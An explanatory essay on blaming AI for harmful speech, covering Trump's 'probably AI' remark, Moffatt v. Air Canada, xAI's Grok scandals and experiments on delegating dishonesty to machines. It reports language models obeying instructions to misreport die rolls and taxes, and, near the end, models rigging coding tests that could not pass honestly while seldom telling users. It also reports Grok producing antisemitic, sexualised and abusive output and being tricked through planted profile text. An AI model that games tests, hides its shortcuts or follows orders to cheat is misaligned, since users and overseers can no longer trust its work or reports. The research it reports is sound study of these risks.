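On 2 September 2025, reporters asked Trump about a viral video that seemed to show someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. He answered, "No, that's probably AI." According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the White House had told several news outlets hours earlier that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Bennett (2025) reports this contradiction in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*.

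Newsday and Smith (2025) both quote Trump as then saying, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*, an Associated Press story published by AM 920 The Answer, also quotes him in the first person, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". He may have been joking, but this is an unusually plain description of how to benefit from the liar's dividend.

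Trump may have been making a sincere guess about the window. He watched the clip on a reporter's phone, said that the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds, and used the word "probably". But a sincere guess casts as much doubt on a real video as a lie does, and it harms the speaker less if it is wrong.

In 2023 the Lincoln Project, a group that campaigns against Donald Trump, released an advertisement called "Feeble" with footage of him stumbling over words. Trump claimed that the group was using AI to make him look bad, and the group told the Associated Press that it had used none. In 2016, by contrast, he apologised to "anyone" who "was offended" after a recording from the television programme *Access Hollywood* caught him boasting about touching women without their consent. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that a person in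 that position can now answer "It's a deepfake", meaning a realistic AI-made imitation.

Governments can also use this reply to dismiss evidence of events. On the day of Trump's remark about the window, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said a video the US government had released of a deadly strike on a boat was very likely AI-made, and described its "almost cartoonish animation". Ñáñez was relying on the same public uncertainty, though not to disown anything he had said or done.

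### Does the lie work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. The experiments used four real scandals, two involving Democrats and two involving Republicans, in which a politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. None of the four politicians was still in office or running for it. Participants read or watched the remark, then saw the politician either stay silent or give a reply the researchers had written.

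The replies that falsely alleged misinformation were either uncertainty claims, which suggested that people can no longer tell what is true, or rallying claims, which blamed the story on the politician's opponents.

| Study | Date | Participants | Form of the scandal | Responses compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty claim, rallying claim |
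| 2 | April 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence and uncertainty claim; then, with another scandal, silence and rallying claim |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Uncertainty claim, simple denial, apology |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | As in Study 1 |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | As in Study 1 |

Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four ratings into one score. Among people who had read about the scandal, the uncertainty claim raised the score by 0.17 standard deviations and the rallying claim by 0.21, pooled across the four studies that used silence as the comparison. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists usually call 0.2 a medium effect.) In Study 1, 44% of those who read about a scandal followed by silence said they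 would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% after either false claim.

The researchers had expected the rallying claim to work mainly on the politician's own side. The gain was largest there, at 0.28, but it was still 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

The lie mostly failed when the remarks were on video. Studies 1 and 4 tested both claims against footage of the same remarks, and three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain in support. The exception was the rallying claim in Study 4, which raised support by 0.14. That study took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high, and only 8% of its participants had not heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in Study 1. The two studies also used different survey companies to recruit participants. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these differences mattered.

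It is less clear why the lie works. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the false claims did not significantly change whether people believed the story. Study 5 used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. The lie probably persuaded some people, while others may have liked that the politician fought back. Compared with silence, a single false claim had no measurable effect on trust in the media.

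In Study 3, the uncertainty claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology did. It earned only 0.06 more than a simple denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Talk of misinformation may therefore add little to the simple lie "I never said that".

These results are limited evidence that blaming AI works. The claims that worked were denials of written reports, and a politician can call an article fake news without mentioning AI. Calling a video a deepfake usually failed when participants had seen the footage. Trump's reply about the window was an uncertainty claim about a video, and that combination failed in both studies.

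The experiments ended in November 2022, however, and convincing AI video has since become easy for anyone to make. As people see more of it, they should find "that's a deepfake" easier to believe, even when it is false. The experiments also left out contradiction, which makes such claims harder to believe. Participants saw no one dispute the politician's reply, whereas reporters could compare Trump's answer with his own staff's statement. Both effects could be large, and the five studies cannot show which matters more.

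### Do voters punish campaigns for using AI?

Americans dislike AI in campaigns, especially when it is used to deceive. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies run in the United States between April and June 2024. In the first, 1,199 people rated a selection from 15 uses of AI. Between 64% and 70% said that each deceptive use, such as deepfakes or fake grassroots comments, violated the norms of campaigning, compared with 48% for using AI to allocate a campaign's resources. But 64% also said the same of automated interactions with supporters, which the researchers classed as a routine campaign operation. Many people seem to object to AI speaking for a campaign even when it isn't used to deceive.

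The second study gave 1,985 people information about deceptive uses of AI, other uses, or no information. Those who read about deception were more worried, but their opinions of the parties did not change significantly. The third study, of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, directly tested whether people penalise parties for deceptive AI use. Participants read about such use by Democratic candidates, the same conduct by Republican candidates, or nothing. Partisans recognised that their own side had violated norms but did not rate their party any lower. Independents and supporters of the opposing party did not lower their ratings of the offending party either. Further statistical tests ruled out any substantial change in ratings.

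So deceptive use of AI does not seem to reduce support for American parties. It is unclear whether it hurts individual candidates, because the researchers measured feelings about parties and described the deception in short texts. A named candidate caught in a particular lie might fare worse, especially in a primary, where voters can punish a candidate without helping the other party. The United States is also unusually polarised, and Jungherr and colleagues warn against assuming that voters elsewhere would react the same way.

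Opinion about AI did change, and AI lost more support than the campaigns that had chosen to deceive. In the second study, 29% of people who had read nothing supported halting AI development and use, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. In the third study, Democrats became more favourable to a halt whichever party had done the deceiving.

Using AI openly does hurt campaigns somewhat, at least when people have little else to judge them by. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The campaign used either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its aim was either to inform or to persuade.

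In both countries, people judged the chatbot more harshly than a human on five of the six outcomes. The sixth, willingness to take part, was about the same for both. On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot's outreach less acceptable by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. Their opinions of the organisation behind it were worse by 0.55 and 0.48 points, a larger drop than when the organisation openly tried to persuade (0.38 and 0.40). Participants only imagined the contact, so a real conversation might leave them with a better or worse impression.

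The two papers probably seem to conflict because people were judging different groups in each. Most Americans already have firm opinions of the Democrats and Republicans, so one more piece of bad news changes little. They had no such opinions of an unnamed campaign that disagreed with them. If that is right, an established party risks little by having a machine say offensive things, while a new campaign group would risk its reputation.

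For Trump and Sarma, pressure from their own side mattered more than any penalty from voters. Trump's post came down soon after he spoke to Tim Scott, the only Black Republican in the Senate, who had publicly called the post the most racist thing he had seen from this White House. The BJP's Assam branch deleted its video because the party's national leaders told it to while Prime Minister Narendra Modi was visiting Malaysia, a mostly Muslim country. An opposition member of parliament had already sent the video to Malaysia's prime minister. Sarma won re-election a few months later, WHYY reported, but too much else was at stake to tell what voters thought of the video.

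## How do companies explain what their chatbots say?

A company whose chatbot causes offence can blame an employee, as politicians do. It can also blame faulty software or the customers who used the chatbot. Air Canada came close to blaming the chatbot itself.

### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests made after the journey.

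Moffatt paid about 1,640 Canadian dollars for flights there and back and applied for the reduction within the week. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that Air Canada denied being liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that, in effect, "Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) presents the phrase about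 a separate legal entity as the airline's own argument, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. Air Canada's actual argument was hardly better, because companies are routinely liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

Rivers reasoned that although a chatbot is interactive, it is still part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for all the information there.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt also had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada replied that the right answer was elsewhere on the site, but it could not explain why a customer should trust one part of the site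 over another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (He seems to have made two ten-dollar slips in his arithmetic, both at Moffatt's expense.)

The case was small and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended it badly. It did not explain how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. An airline with records of careful testing might have been able to argue that it was not at fault, but it is hard to see how any records would have helped it argue that someone else was responsible for the words on its own website.

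### Grok on South Africa

Elon Musk's company xAI has given more sophisticated explanations for what its chatbot, Grok, says. Grok has an account on X, the social network that Musk also controls. Anyone on X can tag the account in a post, and Grok replies publicly. Grok's developer and operator belong to the same business, so neither can blame an outside company. That business also writes Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message.

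In May 2025 Grok started answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an idea unsupported by evidence. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked about a pitcher's pay and got an answer that never mentioned baseball. On 15 May xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt the day before, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company added that this person had bypassed its review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

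The technical part of this explanation is convincing, because a user asking about baseball could not have caused these answers, while a new line in the system prompt would produce the same digression in unrelated conversations. But "unauthorized" only means that an employee broke the company's rules. The BJP used "unauthorised" in much the same way in Assam. xAI did not name the employee or explain how one person could rewrite the instructions of such a prominent account. SpaceDaily points out that Musk had accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". That doesn't show that he was involved in the change, but it makes the employee's identity and reasons more important.

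xAI had also had a warning. In February 2025, users found that Grok was under instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved. He described the culprit as a former employee of the rival company OpenAI who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". The first time this happened, xAI could reasonably blame an individual. Three months later its failure to control who edited the prompt was a larger part of the story.

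After the May episode, xAI promised to tighten its checks, run a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's system prompts. Publishing the prompts made it much easier for outsiders to assess the company's next explanation.

### The July 2025 posts

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend the company added lines to the published prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as long as they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025).

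On 8 July Grok posted that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "anti-white" activism, recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with it, and adopted the name "MechaHitler". eWeek reports that Grok's posts that month also insulted Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and his late mother, after which a Turkish court restricted access to the chatbot's content. Other posts offended Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, responded that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence".

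On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Two days later, xAI gave a longer explanation. It said that late on 7 July, Pacific time, an update to code outside the language model had brought a set of "deprecated", or retired, instructions back into use for 16 hours. The company had run experiments to find which lines caused the problem. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines together led Grok to go along with whatever hatred was already in a thread.

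This explanation was much better than the one in May because other people could test the cause it gave, which was the company's own text. It also accounts for Musk's remark about compliance, since a model instructed to match the tone of a post will be easy to bait. Tests by the New York Times, which The Decoder summarised, support the general idea that the prompt has strong effects. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions the newspaper asked. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt gave xAI considerable but incomplete control.

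Calling the instructions "deprecated" plays down the fact that xAI must have written and used them before retiring them. The 16-hour window also doesn't cover all of Grok's offensive posts. On 5 July, more than two days before the faulty update, Grok had posted that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, as Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) recalls. In June, Musk had asked X's users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and some of them suggested Holocaust denial. So the update may well explain why Grok's posts were so bad on 8 July, but the company's wider effort to make Grok less cautious had already made such posts more likely.

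In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked xAI what checks it had actually introduced since May and whether its evaluations before the July update had shown any sign of trouble. These were the right questions, because a company that admits its instructions caused the posts still has to explain why it didn't notice what those instructions would do.

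A week after the posts, xAI admitted that when a user asked its next model, Grok 4, "What do you think?", the model searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject to align its answer with the company's. xAI explained the fault and changed the prompt, but the explanation made Grok look more like Musk's mouthpiece.

### The sexualised images

xAI's explanation in the next large scandal was that users had asked for the material. The material was pictures rather than words, but the excuse works the same way. In December 2025 Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users. People began replying to women's photographs on X with requests to undress them, and Grok posted the results in the same thread. Some of the pictures showed children.

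The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk posted about the subject. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour on one day in late December.

Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences. On 14 January, he said he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, that it obviously did not act spontaneously, and that it was programmed to refuse illegal requests (LexisNexis, *Elon Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*, 2026). SpaceX Super Intelligence, the SpaceX subsidiary now responsible for Grok, still blamed "bad actors" in November 2026 and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections.

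People requested most of these images, and someone who asks a machine to undress a child is badly at fault whatever the machine's settings. Police have arrested several people for using Grok this way, sometimes after reports from X. Masnick and Bode add in *Grok stories* that in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users over such images while itself facing lawsuits over them.

But the company soon stopped much of the output with two limits it could have imposed before launch. On 8 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and later that month it said nobody could prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Musk had meanwhile asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and called the result "perfect". xAI had also advertised a "spicy" mode. In August 2025, a reporter at The Verge used that mode with an innocuous request and got topless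 videos of the singer Taylor Swift. The reporter hadn't asked for nudity, so it is hard to blame the videos on a bad actor.

Several American states have taken this argument to court. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, and Virginia's attorney general said that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint that also names Musk personally. According to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026), the complaint alleges that managers dismissed or ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users that Grok was prone to produce such material, even unprompted. New Mexico's attorney general objected to companies that release a harmful product and "claim they have no responsibility for what that product does"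 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*).

The states have not yet proved any of this. If New Mexico can produce the warnings, they will matter more than anything xAI has said about its users, because they would show that the company released the tool knowing how people would use it.

### How a chatbot's "apology" became news

The apology that newspapers attributed to Grok at the height of the scandal was written at a user's request. The user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened" with an image of two young girls, and it generated one with an expression of regret, a reference to "a failure in safeguards" and an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter. When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok generated one that included the line "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal." Techdirt's *Journalistic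 Malpractice* (2026) reproduces both and complains that most of the coverage left out the prompt behind the apology.

Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, collected the headlines. Newsweek had "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes", CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, and Reuters began a headline with "Grok says" but later changed it. When reporters asked xAI for comment, the company sent an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

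Reporters on a deadline had no usable statement from the company, so they quoted the Grok account, which was posting fluent sentences about the affair. "Grok said" was literally accurate, but readers would have taken it to mean that somebody at xAI had found the fault and was working on it, and there was no sign of that. Days later, WIRED found that Grok had published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

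An apology commits a person because they admit a wrong and can then be held to the admission. Here a stranger decided there should be an apology, and Grok wrote it. Nobody with authority over Grok had approved the text. In Nickel's terms, it had the content of an apology without the force. xAI had made no promise, so it would not have broken one even if it had never reviewed anything.

A chatbot's text did bind a company in *Moffatt*, but Air Canada and xAI used their chatbots for different purposes. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its services, so they could reasonably take its answers as the airline's. xAI offers Grok as a tool that will write almost anything for anyone, including two contradictory apologies.

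xAI has blurred this distinction itself by using Grok's account for real company statements. It posted its July 2025 explanation there, and KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) duly credited the chatbot with an apology that came from the company. Three days earlier the account had posted that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) attributed that sentence to xAI, while Czopek attributed it to Grok. Nothing in the post's wording settles who was right.

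News reports have continued to confuse a chatbot's statements with its company's. In August 2026 some users of Grok's own website began receiving gibberish. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, notes that xAI did not answer a request for comment, but that Grok's account on X apologized to complaining users and told them that this was a rare, temporary glitch and that all services were working. *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (The American Bazaar, 2026) attributes the assurance about services to xAI.

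Molloy argues that such coverage shifts blame to the chatbot while Musk and his executives escape scrutiny. There is no evidence that xAI planned this, but the company benefits anyway, because it seems to have responded and can still disown every word. Editors could prevent most of this by printing the prompt beside the answer and reporting when the company has not commented. xAI could prevent it more easily by posting its own statements only from an account that no model writes for.

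### Asking a chatbot to insult someone

Users can also use Grok to avoid responsibility for harmful speech. On 10 March 2026, a user of X asked it, in crude German, to "roast", or comically insult, Karin Keller-Sutter, Switzerland's finance minister. Grok produced a string of sexist obscenities about her and her work. Reuters reports that the post ended with an offer of something more extreme or another target.

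Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult. According to Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok's Sexist Outburst*, she directed it against "persons unknown" because the user was known only by an online name. Swissinfo later described him as a Swiss pensioner. She also asked prosecutors to examine whether those responsible at X had made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that people could use it to commit offences. Bern's public prosecutor has opened an investigation. A professor at the University of St. Gallen told World Radio Switzerland that the user was most likely to face prosecution.

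A user like this can say that he only asked for a joke and that the machine chose the words. His excuse is weaker than that of the invented campaign consultant, who could at least say he had not expected an accusation of bribery. Someone who asks for vulgar abuse of a named woman has no reason to be surprised when he gets it. He also made his request in public, so no one has to uncover it, though his name was harder to find.

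The same month, X users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about English football clubs and told it not to hold back. It produced abuse about the Hillsborough stadium disaster, in which 97 Liverpool supporters died, and about the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed eight Manchester United players. When people objected, Grok readily generated a defence that a company lawyer might make, but that no lawyer had to sign. In one reply, which MyJoyOnline quotes, Grok wrote that the posts appeared "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts". In another, which LBC reproduces, it wrote that the Hillsborough post was not hate speech in Britain.

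In August 2026, users put a baseless criminal accusation against Musk and a call to kill him in their own profiles and got Grok to repeat both, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). Blaming users is most reasonable in this case, because they supplied both the accusation and the idea of making it, and used a trick to get it past the model.

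### Dividing the responsibility

Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, told Index on Censorship that a chatbot's output depends so heavily on the prompt that it is "very hard to see" how an engineer upstream could be liable. Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, replied in effect that companies must take responsibility because they design and build the chatbot and choose its training data. Hall's argument applies to the people who planted words in their profiles, but not at all to the user who asked about baseball. Goodin's applies to the South African posts, but is less persuasive when someone has worked hard to defeat a reasonable safeguard.

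Responsibility can be divided by what each party could have changed. The user chooses the target and the kind of statement, and is responsible for both and for spreading the result. The operator decides whether the output goes to one person or to the public. If X had kept Grok's answers private until a user chose to post them, a stranger could still have made a degrading picture of a woman, but Grok would not have put it beneath her photograph. The developer decides what the model will refuse and how it behaves when nobody has told it to be offensive. Grok, not the pensioner, offered to insult Keller-Sutter more harshly or move on to somebody else.

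One party's responsibility for a harmful post does not reduce another's. The post about Keller-Sutter required both the pensioner's request and xAI's weak limits, so either he or the company could have prevented it. In January 2026, Malaysia's communications regulator took this view of the sexualised images, investigating users of X and planning to summon the company as well (Fortune, 2026). xAI is right that its users behaved badly, but their behaviour does not settle whether xAI is also responsible.

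The company's share of the responsibility also grows as it learns how people misuse its chatbot. A careful developer may fail to anticipate a new trick the first time someone uses it. By March 2026, though, Grok had been producing abuse on request for months, in public and in several languages, and its owners could expect people to keep asking. Vibe 107.6 reports that when British MPs questioned X's head of global government affairs, Wifredo Fernández, about the football posts, he called some of the responses "unacceptable" and did not blame the users. He said engineers were working to make sure it did not happen again, and so conceded that the company was able to prevent it.

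## Does giving orders to a machine make people more willing to do wrong?

The pensioner who asked Grok to insult Switzerland's finance minister might have posted similar obscenities himself if no chatbot had been available. In that case, Grok changed little except the wording. But if delegating the insult made him more willing to have it posted, chatbots increase the amount of abuse as well as giving people an excuse for it. Nobody can rerun his case without the chatbot, but economists can test simpler cases repeatedly, and they began with human intermediaries.

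### Handing the job to another person

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly could either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, often close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

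In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), students in Zurich played in groups of four for 20 points. The first player could give everyone five points, or give himself and the second player nine each and leave the last two players with one each. In some versions, he could also pass the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. In some versions, one of the last two players could spend a point to punish the others by taking away up to seven of their points.

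First players who made the unfair choice themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they passed the choice to a second player who then chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% passed the choice on when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not.

The option to delegate did not make unfair outcomes more common, though. With punishment possible, 38% of groups ended up with the unfair split when the first player had to choose for himself, and 39% when he could delegate. But the share of first players who chose the fair split themselves fell from 63% to 28%, and second players made up most of the difference by choosing fairly. The two conditions had only 32 and 36 groups, so these figures are rough. They suggest that when people pass on a decision, human intermediaries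 can limit the harm because many intermediaries behave decently.

This study's closest equivalent to a machine was a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. First players who left the choice to the die lost 2.98 points if the result was unfair, compared with 4.64 if they chose the unfair split themselves. Using a device that obviously had no intentions therefore spared them some punishment, though less than using a person did. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that selfish principals also escaped some punishment by using a person who could choose only between two unfair outcomes.

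### Vague goals and die rolls

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiments with machines. They used the die-roll task, a standard test of dishonesty that predicts behaviour such as fare-dodging. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns that many US cents, so a person who rolls a one and reports a six gains five cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

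Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple computer program report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

| Method | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | Reported each roll | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | Rules that always matched the roll | About 75% |
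| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | The accurate set | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The accuracy end of the dial | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants, and those assigned to a machine had to use it. In the second, 801 participants could choose between using the machine and reporting the rolls themselves. About half chose the machine, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first study.

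Köbis and colleagues propose that people avoid profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report every roll of 1 as a 6 has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention a false number, since the program works out how to get the money.

This probably explains much of the difference between the rules and the dial, but it can't explain the fall from 95% to 75%. Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie in full, yet cheating was still more common than when participants reported the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Something about having a program do the reporting seems to have made cheating easier even when the instruction was explicit.

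The 15% figure for the dial also needs careful interpretation, because anyone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the research, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this condition cheated as much as possible. But the overall pattern does not depend on the scoring. It also appeared when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers, and when they relabelled the dial so that participants set how far the program should prioritise profit.

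The evidence for the psychological explanation is more indirect. The researchers asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers. They had also predicted that more people would choose the machine when the interface was vague, but about half chose it whichever interface they were offered. People do not seem to have sought out the vague interfaces as cover, although many of those who used one took advantage of it.

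### Asking a machine and asking a person

Most people instruct a chatbot in sentences, as they would a person. This makes the comparison fairer, because the wording can be the same for both. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. Participants then said which numbers they had wanted each agent to report.

About 25% of the instructions were meant to produce some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules and far below the 85% with the dial. Participants were not significantly more likely to ask the chatbot to cheat than to ask the human. Outside raters who did not know whether an instruction was for the chatbot or the human saw no difference either.

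A second task, about tax, did show a small difference. In it, 695 people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then wrote instructions for declaring it. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. The difference was statistically significant and could add up to a lot of money across a whole country, but it was much smaller than the effect of the dial.

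Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, said in the institute's announcement that AI can lead people to request things they would not do themselves, "nor potentially request from other humans". The studies support the first claim well, but they offer only weak evidence that people would hesitate to ask the same of a human. Every participant wrote to both human and machine agents, and some may have treated the two alike to be consistent, which would have hidden part of the difference. But on this evidence, the way people give an order affects their honesty much more than whether a person or a machine receives it.

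The design of AI products therefore matters. A chatbot user who wants a critic smeared has to type something, and typing even a hint makes her think about what she is asking for. Using a slider for aggressiveness or choosing a preset personality takes less thought. xAI's "spicy" mode was one such option. *The power to harm* (Gratch and Fast, 2022) observes that people can increasingly tell AI assistants how to do a job as well as what to do, and so in effect dictate the assistant's ethics. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis similarly listed the design of the system as a third source of responsibility, alongside the user and the developer.

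People can also get dishonest results by picking a dishonest agent. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various agents had reported die rolls in the past and let them choose one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An operator who chooses an AI model for its lack of restraint does much the same thing, without ever giving it an improper instruction.

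### Whether the agent obeys

The difference between people and machines was much larger in how often they obeyed orders to cheat. Köbis and colleagues gave the die-roll instructions to 975 human agents and to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted, but they fully obeyed only 42% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In the tax task, people obeyed 26% of such instructions and GPT-4 obeyed 61%.

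In the tax results, people and GPT-4 declared the full income equally often, in 35% of cases, when the principal wanted to declare nothing. But people declared part of the income in another 39% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 4%. A press officer ordered to destroy a critic might likewise compromise by writing something merely unkind. If machines generally don't soften orders this way, replacing people with them removes an unplanned limit on the harm.

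Köbis and colleagues then tried three newer models on the die-roll task. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers added one of three messages to discourage cheating. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that reporting the die roll inaccurately is dishonest, and the third was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the principal's instruction.

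With GPT-4, any of the six combinations made honesty the most common response. With the three newer models, only the ban at the end of the principal's instruction did. Köbis told Scientific American that with only their built-in safeguards, the models were "very compliant with full dishonesty", especially in the die-roll task.

Someone who wants a machine to lie will not add a ban on lying, so the company running the system would have to insert one automatically and know in advance what to ban. Choosing what to ban may be easier for harmful speech than for cheating in general, since a rule against accusing named people of crimes without evidence would cover many cases, though nobody tested such a rule here.

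The researchers compared these older models in December 2024 and January 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparisons with the models of late 2026. More recent tests have mostly measured instead whether a model cheats when nobody has told it to.

In one such experiment, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests was wrong. Each model made 120 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of them, the Chinese models Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 69% and 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the three models cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27% of the time.

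Britain's AI Security Institute found lower rates of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where models had to find a hidden item without breaking set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the coding tasks was 86%, and some of the difference must come from those tasks having no honest solution.

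These results matter for vague instructions. An operator who only sets a goal relies on the model to reject bad ways of reaching it, and current models vary greatly in how reliably they do that. The results don't show how a current model would respond to a plain order to lie, because a model could refuse that order and still cut corners when left alone with a difficult goal.

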